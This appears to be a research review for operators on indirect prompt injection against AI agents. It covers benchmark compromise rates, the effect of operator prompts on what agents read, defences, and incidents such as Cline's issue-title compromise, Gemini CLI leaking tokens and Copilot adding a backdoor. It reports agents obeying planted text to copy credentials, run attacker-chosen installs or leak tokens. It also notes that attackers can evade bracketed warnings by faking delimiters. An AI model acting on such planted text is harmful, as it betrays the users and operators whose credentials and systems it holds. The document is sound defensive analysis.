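Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without any defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as an altered credential, gave an average of 15.4%. In a sample that deliberately included many disputed runs, GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 compromises that human reviewers identified.

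Compromise rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A cost limit cut off Sonnet's runs, so its low rate isn't evidence that it is robust, and its rate was 11.4% under the automatic checks. Newer models weren't always safer, and GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

GPT-5 also finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, often because it treated the planted instruction as part of the job. GPT-4o-mini did the same when Nguyen and colleagues asked it to remove insecure cryptography from a project. A fake audit notice in the terminal contained an instruction to verify the project's cloud credentials first. The model read the credentials, copied them into a file in the project, and went back to removing the insecure cryptography. An operator who checks only whether the task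 was finished wouldn't notice this attack.

In INFUSE, an agent could sometimes finish the task without opening the poisoned file, whereas in the competition the model always received the competitor's text because it was already in the conversation. A low attack success rate in INFUSE may therefore mean that the agent resisted the attack or that it never read it.

The harness affected the results too. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) worked again, so operators shouldn't apply a success rate from one harness to another. The result doesn't prove that the products are safer overall, because the researchers didn't replay attacks that had failed in the simple harness, and some of those might have worked.

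### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are several generations old. Developers publish results for newer ones in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Some of Anthropic's cards give separate results for coding, computer use and browser use against attackers who adapt to the model's responses.

Resistance to hijacking has improved, but unevenly across surfaces. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

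If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts and almost 100% long before the 200th. Some targets must therefore have been much harder than others, so an operator can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using the single-attempt success rate alone.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did much better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found the largest gains in coding, computer use and browser use. Resistance to attacks on coding had also improved in Claude Fable 5, released the month before. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed the card, reports that adaptive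 attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly in a message, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content.

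Given these figures, the newest models would probably score far better on LivePI and INFUSE than the models tested there. Operator instructions still matter, because an agent that obeys one attack in 200 can be compromised if an instruction makes it read thousands of attacks. The developers also tested their own models, usually in their own products, so an operator with a different harness may get worse results. OpenClaw's group chat problem, for example, affected every model equally.

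Comparing rates from different tests is also a poor way to rank models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, so some disagreement is unsurprising, and tests of prompt injection alone might agree more.

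### Required reading, long runs and early results

Telling an agent to read something could make attacks more successful as well as more frequent, since the agent may treat required material as part of its orders. The best evidence comes from five INFUSE tasks on which attacks succeeded between 36% and 52% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that all five task prompts told the agent, in effect, that it must read particular material.

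This is only a lead, because the researchers chose the five tasks for their high rates and didn't code any tasks with low rates for comparison. If most of the other 35 tasks also have "must read" wording, the wording doesn't explain the high rates. The five tasks also shared other features that could explain the result, including several surfaces for planting text, attacks that fitted the task well, and a need to explore before acting. In addition, the wording was in the user's request, not in an operator's system prompt. A proper test would run the same tasks and attacks with and without the wording, and record whether the agent opened the poisoned file in each run.

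In INFUSE, a given model's longer runs were no more likely to end in compromise than its shorter ones (the correlation was about zero), even though an agent that takes more steps usually reads more. Across models, those that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be compromised more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. That comparison covers only about 15 models, so it could be chance, and the models that take more steps probably differ in other ways that matter more. An operator who caps the number of tool calls therefore can't count on fewer attacks succeeding, particularly if the planted text is in something the agent reads early.

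There is some evidence that hijacking depends on when the agent reads the planted instruction. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks, each designed for a sequence of three tools, and varied the position of the planted instruction from the first tool result to the fifth.

| Position of the attack | Attacks that succeeded | Runs that never reached the attack |
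|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Second result | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Third result | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Fourth result | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fifth result | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The attack succeeded less often at the second position mostly because the agent finished before reaching it. Among the runs that did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position and 4 of 7 at the second, a much smaller drop than the one across all runs. The study is small, but it separates exposure to an attack from susceptibility to it better than the larger tests do.

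An instruction such as "read the ticket thread first" makes the agent almost certain to see text written by outsiders. An instruction to check the order record first, and open the thread only if the record doesn't answer the question, might make the agent less likely to see that text. Rashidi didn't test operator instructions, but the results make this change reasonable to try.

Twelve of the 18 successes (67%) came from the first tool result, so Rashidi proposes cleaning only that result as a low-overhead defence. The 67% is the share of successes at that position, not the measured effect of a filter. It also depends on the design, which put equal numbers of attacks at each position and included two positions beyond the end of the planned sequence. If the first result in a deployment always comes from a trusted database, cleaning it would achieve almost nothing.

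GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't carry out a single attack in the same tasks, partly because it often answered without calling any tool. When the attack was in the first result, it called no tools in nine of 20 runs and resisted the attack in the other 11. An operator instruction to always use a tool would remove the protection that came from not calling one.

### Warnings in the operator's prompt

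Operator instructions can also make an agent harder to hijack. Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences with 20 of their attacks, five fairly small models, and up to ten tasks on which agents had been most vulnerable. The most effective defence was a written warning that put the user's task in brackets and told the agent to follow only the text inside them, ignoring any instructions in files, terminal output or other data. The harness repeated a short version of the warning after every command.

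| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Warning with repeated reminders | 14.3% |
| Labels marking each result as untrusted | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing each result to remove commands | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

An operator could add such a warning with almost no effort. It worked much better than the vague caution about commercial partners in Wang's experiment on tool choice, perhaps because it specified what the model should ignore. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks with unusually high success rates, and they tested four of the models with the warning on only seven of the ten tasks, so we can't assume the same 44-point drop on other tasks.

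The warning raised the share of tasks that the judge considered complete by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 17 for Gemma 3 12B. An agent that isn't distracted by attacks is more likely to finish its task. But files also contain legitimate instructions, such as the setup steps in a README, and a model that takes the warning literally may ignore them. An operator whose agent depends on context files would have to say which files the agent may obey.

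The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to get around the warning. Its brackets and labels are easy to imitate, and an attacker who knew its wording could close the bracket and open a new one. In the competition, fake formatting and delimiters were among the most effective strategies against both Claude and GPT models. The warning would probably protect less well against attackers who knew its wording, but how much less is unknown.

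### Filters and permission policies

The two classifiers performed poorly. With either one in place, attacks still succeeded about three-quarters as often as before. Their developers built them to detect unsafe chat messages, not commands hidden in terminal output, and Nguyen and colleagues used a single yes-or-no question for both, so the result may not apply to filters designed for prompt injection. Paraphrasing slightly increased the attack success rate for two of the five models.

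Permission policies restrict what an agent can do even if it obeys an attack. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two existing designs, Progent and CaMeL, which derive a list of permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Neither clearly reduced attack success for any of the five models. With Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and for three of the four models with task-completion data, the share of completed tasks fell by roughly two-thirds or more.

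These results are weak evidence about the original designs. Progent normally checks structured tool calls, which are easier to classify than free-form shell commands, and the full version of CaMeL replaces much of the agent's normal loop. The results may also miss some of the benefit, because the judge can count a run as compromised if the agent tries to follow the planted instruction, even if the policy stops the action from doing any damage.

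Zhao and colleagues got a far better result with a similar idea. They combined a filter for suspicious phrases with a policy that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0%. In a set of harmless tasks, it blocked one of 899 tool calls and sent eight for review.

LivePI counts an attack as successful only if it achieves its goal, so a policy gets full credit even if it stops only the final action. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules specifically for the resources in their test, such as the cryptocurrency wallet, so an attack with a goal that the rules didn't anticipate might get through. They also tried the defence on only one model.

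The 0% figure also counts calls sent for human review as failed attacks. Most of the testers in Anthropic's permission study let a dangerous command through, so reviewers might approve some of those calls. An operator can rely less on reviewers by having the policy block actions the agent never needs to take, such as turning off the firewall, and saving review for actions that are sometimes legitimate.

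## What deployed agents are told to use and what they use

Anthropic and OpenAI are also operators, since they run products on their own models, and both have published some of those products' instructions. These prompts are good evidence of what real operators tell agents to read. Usage data covers some of what agents do, but mostly for other agents with different prompts, so outsiders can't match a published instruction to the traffic it produces.

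### Anthropic's prompts for its Claude apps

Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page whose prompts are in English, has three versions. The April version's instructions on tool use differ from those in the two autumn versions.

| Version | What Anthropic tells Claude to do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | Try a tool that might clear up an ambiguous request before asking the user | More reads from search, calendars and other connected sources |
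| 16 April 2026 | Search again if the results are off target | More search results |
| 16 April 2026 | Look for a connected app that can send a message or update a document before offering a draft | Few extra reads, but more actions in outside systems |
| 30 October and 9 November 2026 | Read the relevant skill file (instructions for a type of task) before the user's uploaded file | More reads of skill files, and later reads of uploads |
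| 30 October and 9 November 2026 | Look up the label of a child's medicine on the web and check it against an official copy | More web pages, some of them on official sites |

The line about connected apps affects potential harm more than exposure. Anthropic reasons that someone who asks for an update to the team wiki "wants the action done, not a draft to copy". But copying a draft gives the user a chance to notice something wrong in it. If the agent posts the update itself, planted text can reach an outside system more directly.

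The skill-file rule makes Claude read Anthropic's preferred guidance for a task before it opens the user's document, which it still opens just as often. Rashidi's small experiment weakly supports this order, since planted text was most effective in the first result the agent read. But if a stranger wrote the skill file, Claude reads the stranger's text first.

The medicine rule adds exposure to attack in a narrow set of conversations, probably for a good reason. Without it, Claude might give a dose from memory. The rule has Claude search for the product's label and then check it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government database. An attacker would find it hard to plant text on DailyMed, but the first search could lead to any website. The Opus 5 prompt of 24 July had no such rule (Anthropic, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026), but Anthropic had added it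 by 9 November (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

By the autumn, Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.7's April guidance on ambiguity and connected apps with a shorter section on finding tools. Claude starts with an incomplete list of tools and has to find the rest with a tool called tool_search, which Anthropic tells it to treat as "free". In Anthropic's example, a user asks "did my team win last night", and Claude reads personal data to find out which team the user supports, then live data to get the score.

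A prompt can increase an agent's exposure to attack even in a chat without the relevant tool. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (9 June 2026) includes an instruction for Claude to suggest turning on web search when its knowledge may be out of date. A user who accepts gives the agent web access for the rest of the conversation.

### The prompts Anthropic doesn't publish

These published versions probably leave out the most important tool instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic keeps private. The published updates also don't apply to the API, so a company that builds its own product on Claude starts without them.

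Willison asked Claude why he couldn't find part of its instructions in the published Fable 5.1 prompt. Claude replied that the core prompt was followed by blocks for whichever features were on, including memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but this account fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an anonymous and unofficial comparison, may include one of the missing instructions. It states that Claude "must search before answering" any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. If the text is genuine, this line could affect web exposure more than everything in the table above, because people ask such questions constantly and Claude might otherwise answer many of them from memory.

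### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, Codex CLI, is open source, so its prompts are public. In the GPT-5.1 prompt from release 0.152.0, OpenAI tells the model to search files with the program rg because it is much faster than alternatives such as grep. OpenAI had the same line in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max prompt by 19 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

Removing this line would probably have a large effect on which program the agent runs and almost none on its exposure to attack, because both programs search much the same files. An operator who measured only how often the agent obeyed its tool instructions would greatly overestimate the line's importance.

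Other lines in the GPT-5.1 prompt do change what the agent reads:

- The agent should use git log and git blame, which display a project's history, when it needs more context. This adds reads of commit messages, which any contributor can write.
- It shouldn't reread a file after editing it. This removes reads, but of text the agent has only just seen.
- When a user is approving its actions, it should generally wait to run tests until the user is ready. This delays or removes reads of test output.

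None of these lines sends the agent to the web or a public issue tracker, so they probably expose it to few outsiders.

OpenAI also told the model that it "must obey" any AGENTS.md file covering the files it changes. Codex loads the main AGENTS.md files alongside the developer message, so the agent has their text before it starts work. Direct instructions from the operator or user still take precedence. But the prompt raises the agent's susceptibility to attacks through AGENTS.md files, as well as its exposure to them, because OpenAI has told the model to obey whatever the files contain.

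One setting limits what Codex reads from the web more than any of these lines do. OpenAI says that Codex's web search by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains, not live pages. OpenAI expects this to reduce exposure to planted text, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, since the index could contain a hostile page. When a user gives Codex full access to the machine, the default changes to live results, so Codex reads the least controlled version of the web when it can do the most damage.

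OpenAI's tool preferences may spread well beyond Codex, because its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex advises developers who are adapting their own harnesses to start with the Codex-Max prompt if they can. A preference for rg does no harm when thousands of products copy it, but an instruction that sent agents to a public surface would spread just as easily.

### Advice that reverses from one model to the next

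Both companies publish advice on adjusting prompts for particular models, and some of it concerns models that use tools too much or too little. The advice for Claude has changed direction more than once in under a year.

*Prompt Engineering Gaps* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models. Operators had often written forceful prompts because older models called tools too rarely, and the same wording might make the newer models call them too often. Anthropic advised toning down phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...".

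Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's advice, describes Opus 4.7 as more selective about calling tools and less likely to start subagents (additional agents that handle part of a task). Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* warns that replacing Opus 4.6 can require some tuning of prompts and harnesses.

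The advice for Opus 5 again favoured restraint. Anthropic reported that the model is better at delegating to subagents without being told to, and at checking its own work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* recommends that developers remove verification instructions written for earlier models, because they make Opus 5 check too much. Checking often means rerunning tests, reopening files or repeating a search, so an outdated instruction could add a lot of reading.

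OpenAI currently gives the opposite advice on verification. *Using GPT-6.2* suggests asking the model to verify that it has finished. It also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and suggests adding wording such as "Bias towards action". An operator who uses one prompt for both Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 can't follow both companies' advice.

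Both companies have also recommended shorter prompts. OpenAI advised developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start with the smallest prompt that does the job, then adjust the tool descriptions and other settings against representative examples. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Anthropic concludes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had been overconstraining the agent. Transcripts of its staff's sessions contained conflicting instructions from the system prompt, skill files and users, sometimes within a single request.

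A shorter prompt gives an operator fewer lines to check, but it may also leave more of the agent's tool use to habits from training, which the operator can't read.

### Why the same prompt produces different traffic

Upgrading a model can change how often it calls a tool on its own and how strongly it responds to an instruction about that tool. These changes can go in opposite directions. In an invented example, the appliance shop's prompt includes the line "You MUST search the web if you are unsure." With the old model, the agent runs 200 searches per 1,000 tickets without the line and 300 with it. With the new model, it runs 150 without the line and 700 with it, so it searches less on its own but responds more strongly to the instruction.

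If the shop compared the two models without its own prompt, it would expect the upgrade to cut web exposure by a quarter. In its actual product, web searches more than double, because the same unedited line adds 550 searches instead of 100.

Upgrading to a new model can also move an operator's instructions, even if the operator changes no code. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places text from one of its API's instruction fields after the conversation's input. It recommends putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start instead, to reduce the cost of processing repeated text. The change in position could also affect how closely the model follows any tool rules in that field.

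Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers 16 models and puts the advice specific to each model first. Operators may not revise their prompts as carefully for each model. People usually complain when an agent uses a tool too rarely, but overuse may only show up as a larger bill and a longer log. Operators therefore have more reason to add forceful wording than to remove it, and the wording they keep could have a stronger effect on a later model.

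### What developers write in context files

Context files show more broadly what people ask agents to do, because so many are public. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues searched 8,370 GitHub projects that had at least five stars and contributions from coding agents. They found context files in the main folders of 1,925 (23%). Of the resulting 2,303 files, 922 were for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot.

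The researchers sorted the files' content into 16 types of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Test procedures | 75.9% |
| Implementation details | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Most developers give agents some guidance on testing, and testing usually means running commands. This guidance seems to have led to more test runs in the experiment that compared agents with and without context files. The files vary in length, with one Python library's file at 21 lines and another project's at 329 lines in 74 sections.

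These percentages can't be used to estimate how exposed agents are to attack. A file counts towards the testing figure whether it contains one test command or a detailed procedure to follow after every edit. Test commands mostly make an agent read its own project's output, which outsiders have few ways to influence. The instruction types also don't separate out the instructions that matter most for exposure, such as those to read issue threads or search the web.

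The 85% of projects whose files lack security instructions aren't necessarily easy to attack, since they may rely on permissions in the harness, which wouldn't appear in the file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues were also mainly concerned with whether the agent writes secure code. An instruction to validate user input would presumably count as a security instruction, but it doesn't stop planted text from hijacking the agent.

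Developers also added much more to the files than they deleted. This fits the idea that instructions stay in place after the models they were written for are replaced, although the study didn't measure how often individual tool instructions became outdated.

### What agents call in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half came from software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

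Tool use is therefore highly concentrated by industry, but these figures are shares by type of work, not type of tool. Software engineering includes file reads, shell commands and web searches, which differ greatly in their exposure to attack. An operator can't tell from these figures what fraction of calls reach the web or an inbox.

Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to tasks that need many of them. Suppose a coding task takes 40 calls on average and any other task takes 8 (invented figures). If half of all calls are for coding, only one in six tasks is a coding task. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. Counting calls is reasonable for estimating how much agents read in total, but it makes coding look more dominant than counting products or users would.

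Anthropic had Claude rate each action's risk from 1 to 10, based on how much harm it could do if something went wrong. Calls in one group, where agents monitored email and alerted people to urgent business messages, averaged 1.7 for risk but 7.5 for autonomy. Yet such agents read email from strangers, and the public hijacking competition included an attack on a nearly identical task. The risk score is closer to c in the expected-harm formula, the harm from a successful attack, than to exposure.

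Claude also classified 73% of calls as having a human involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. The first figure is probably too high, since manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. Some apparent actions may have been tests. For example, Anthropic couldn't tell whether financial trades were real, and believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

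### Published, installed and called

Counts of tools can mean different things depending on their source. A public registry lists the tools that developers have published, whether or not anyone uses them. An operator's configuration lists the tools the operator has installed, which an agent could call. Only the harness's log records which tools the agent called.

In the Opus 4.7 prompts, an installed tool can be missing from the model's initial list, in which case Claude has to find it through tool_search before calling it. An instruction to search for tools can therefore give Claude access to an email tool that was already installed but not listed.

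An agent can call a tool without being exposed to attack, for example when a search returns nothing. A log that records only the tool's name doesn't distinguish that search from one that returned 20 pages written by strangers. To estimate exposure, an operator has to know what each call returned and who could have written it.

### What a busy tool does and doesn't prove

Suppose the appliance shop's prompt tells its agent to read the ticket thread first, and the agent opens the thread for 900 of every 1,000 tickets. The shop can't tell from the log how many of those threads the agent would have opened without the instruction. If most customers write about disputed refunds, the agent might have opened 850 anyway, so the instruction added only 50. If most customers want to know where a parcel is, the instruction may have added several hundred.

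Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Claude Code, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across several model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more, gave it harder tasks and benefited from product improvements.

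Turn length then fell somewhat. Anthropic says this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Longer turns probably involve more tool calls, so the number of calls could have risen and fallen over these months even if no instructions changed.

The work also changed. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%, based on pay for comparable freelance jobs. More valuable tasks may need different tools.

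Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". All three probably also shape what the agent reads. An operator's instructions are only one part of the product, alongside its tool list, permissions and interface.

Dated prompts could help separate these causes. Anthropic added the rule about children's medicines to Opus 5's prompt between July and November 2026 without replacing the model. If it added the rule to chats with web search at the same time, it could compare how often Claude searched in conversations about children's medicines before and after the change. It could use conversations about adults' medicines to estimate how much searching had changed for other reasons, such as new users or edits elsewhere in the prompt. The comparison would require Anthropic's private logs, because the published prompts show the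 instruction but not how often Claude searched.

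## Attacks that entered through a prescribed workflow

Companies rarely publish their agents' logs, but after an attack or a security disclosure, outsiders sometimes learn both the agent's instructions and the hostile text it read. In the clearest cases, a software project had set up an agent to process every issue the public filed. One of those projects, Cline, suffered a real attack, while the other such cases are demonstrations by security researchers.

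| Case | Real or demonstration | What led the agent to the text | Who could write it | Would the agent have read it without an operator instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Real attack | A workflow that triaged every new issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Almost certainly not |
| Google's Gemini CLI, late 2025 | Demonstration | A prompt to review each new issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Almost certainly not |
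| GitHub Agentic Workflows, July 2026 | Demonstration | A workflow that had the agent read issues | Anyone with a GitHub account | Probably not |
| Context7, March 2026 | Demonstration | A rule to use the service, or a developer's question | Anyone who listed a library there | Often |
| GitHub Copilot, August 2025 | Demonstration | A maintainer who assigned it an issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes |
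| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Real event | The user's cloud task | Alibaba Cloud | Yes |

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue on the project's GitHub page. The prompt gave Claude the role of the project's "GitHub issue first responder" and included the issue's title. According to *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the security researcher who found the flaw, this let any stranger put instructions in the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands.

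The researcher tested the attack on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, a specially written title caused Claude to install software the researcher had chosen. An attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

The workflow ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the public hijacking competition. An operator who relied on its 0.5% average in that competition would have badly underestimated the risk from a proven attack like this one. The title arrived in the workflow's prompt rather than in a tool result, so the model probably had less reason to treat it as text from an outsider.

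Cline's maintainers didn't respond to a private report on 1 January or to several follow-ups. Several nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested tampering, so someone had probably already gained access. The maintainers removed the workflow on 9 February, the day adnanthekhan published the flaw, which had been open for 50 days. The next day, an anonymous emailer told adnanthekhan that they had working credentials for Cline. The company replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on developers' machines.

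LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of that version in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The number of machines is less certain than the title implies, because one developer or automated build can download a package several times. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline considered OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence that the release had exposed user data. An attacker with the same credential could have published malicious code instead.

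Without the workflow, no agent would have read new issues automatically. A maintainer might have given an agent a few issues by hand, but would have chosen which ones and might have noticed a strange title. The operator's set-up therefore created nearly all of the exposure.

The prescribed workflow exposed the agent to hostile titles, but most of the harm came from excess permissions. Triage doesn't require an agent that can run any command, and the release process didn't need to share stored files with the triage job. The credentials for test releases also worked for production releases. If Cline had limited the agent to reading files and using a few GitHub commands, as adnanthekhan recommended, the agent would have read just as many hostile titles but could have done much less damage. Cline instead removed the workflow, which ended that exposure, and stopped its release jobs from using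 the shared files.

Nobody has proved that the intruder got in through an issue title. The researcher calls it the most obvious route and presumes that the person behind the February release used it, while LWN presents it as fact in its headline. If the intruder used another route, the case would still show that the workflow was vulnerable, but not that an attacker had exploited it.

### Other agents that read every issue

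The security company Aikido had described the same weakness in late 2025. In its main example, from Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, Google used Gemini to triage issues for its coding agent, Gemini CLI. One step of the prompt told the model to review each issue's title and body. In a private copy of the project with test credentials, Aikido filed an issue containing hidden instructions, and the agent published its access tokens in the issue's text. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

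Aikido found the pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies, which it hasn't named. These companies had a vulnerable set-up but weren't necessarily attacked. Some of the workflows Aikido found could be attacked only by people with special access to the project.

An operator can't fix the problem just by keeping the issue text out of the prompt. When Aikido tested Claude Code's GitHub integration with access open to everyone, Aikido could almost always make it leak a privileged token, even when Claude fetched the issue text with a tool. By default, only someone with write access to the project can trigger the integration. But most people who report bugs to an open-source project don't have write access, so an operator who wants every issue triaged has to turn that protection off.

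The companies that build the models had similar trouble in their own projects. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Novee Security showed that an account with no privileges could open an issue and run code on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's coding-agent repositories. Months earlier, Google had fixed the flaw that Aikido found. According to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026), the same technique could hijack the agent's next scheduled run on OpenAI's repository. A scheduled agent starts without a user, so an attacker can leave text for it to read on its next run.

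A July demonstration depended more on permissions. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a project's owner write an agent's standing instructions in ordinary text. Noma Labs found that a public issue could make a misconfigured agent read a private repository and publish its contents, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The agent read the issue because of its workflow, but its access to the private repository was a separate permission. If the owner had limited the agent to the public repository, it would have had nothing secret to publish.

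These cases show that attackers can get in through text that an agent has to process. They are weaker evidence about instructions such as "read the ticket thread first", which leave the agent to decide whether to make the tool call. At Cline, the agent made no such decision, because a new issue started the agent and put the issue's title in its prompt.

### A documentation service with a hidden channel

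Context7 supplies coding agents with current documentation for software libraries. A team might add "always check Context7 before using a library" to its AGENTS.md file. The rule could look like a safety improvement because it replaces open-web searches with one specialist service. MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026) points out that Context7 offers an agent only two tools, neither of which can write a file or run a command.

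Anyone who listed a library on Context7 could attach custom instructions for AI assistants, and Noma Labs found that the service passed them on without filtering. An agent that looked up the library received these instructions along with the documentation, and could carry out malicious ones with its other tools. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the theft of credentials from a developer's files among the possible results.

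Noma Labs reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and Upstash, the company that runs Context7, fixed it five days later by filtering the custom instructions and adding other safeguards. The flaw became public on 5 March. PointGuard AI reported no evidence of a real attack at that point. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 had about 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million downloads. Those figures roughly indicate its popularity, but not how many agents ever looked up a hostile entry.

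The effect of an "always check Context7" rule is harder to judge than that of Cline's workflow. Many developers ask for documentation directly, and an agent with the service installed may well use it without being told to. The rule doesn't determine which library the agent looks up, so a hostile entry for an obscure library would reach few agents however strictly they followed the rule. It probably adds some lookups and moves others from the web to Context7. Before February 2026, an operator could reasonably have expected that move to reduce the risk. The mistake would have been to assume that a, the expected-harm formula's term for the chance that a read contains an attack, was close to zero because the service looked official.

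### When the user's request explains more

The attack in Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) also begins with a public GitHub issue. The attacker files what looks like a helpful report, a maintainer assigns GitHub's Copilot agent to fix the problem, and hidden text in the issue leads Copilot to add a backdoor to the software. This was a demonstration with no victims. Copilot had to read the issue to do the job the maintainer assigned, so an operator instruction to read the issue first would have added no exposure.

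Another case became public in early December 2026. A developer's agent had been querying Alibaba Cloud through the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some of the responses began to include instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name and IP address, along with the agent's task, operating instructions and list of tools. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop writing such countermeasures as prompts.

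The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no evidence that any agent had handed over the data. Only one developer reported the behaviour, and another forum user couldn't reproduce it. The agent was querying the service because of the user's task, so an operator instruction didn't cause the exposure. But an instruction to use only the official tool, though normally sensible, would have led the agent to the hostile text, because the service returned that text only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string.

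The request for operating instructions also matters because an attacker who collected the instructions and tool lists of many agents would know which surfaces each agent reads.

### How common planted instructions are on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) provides the best count of prompt injections on web pages. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, out of 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

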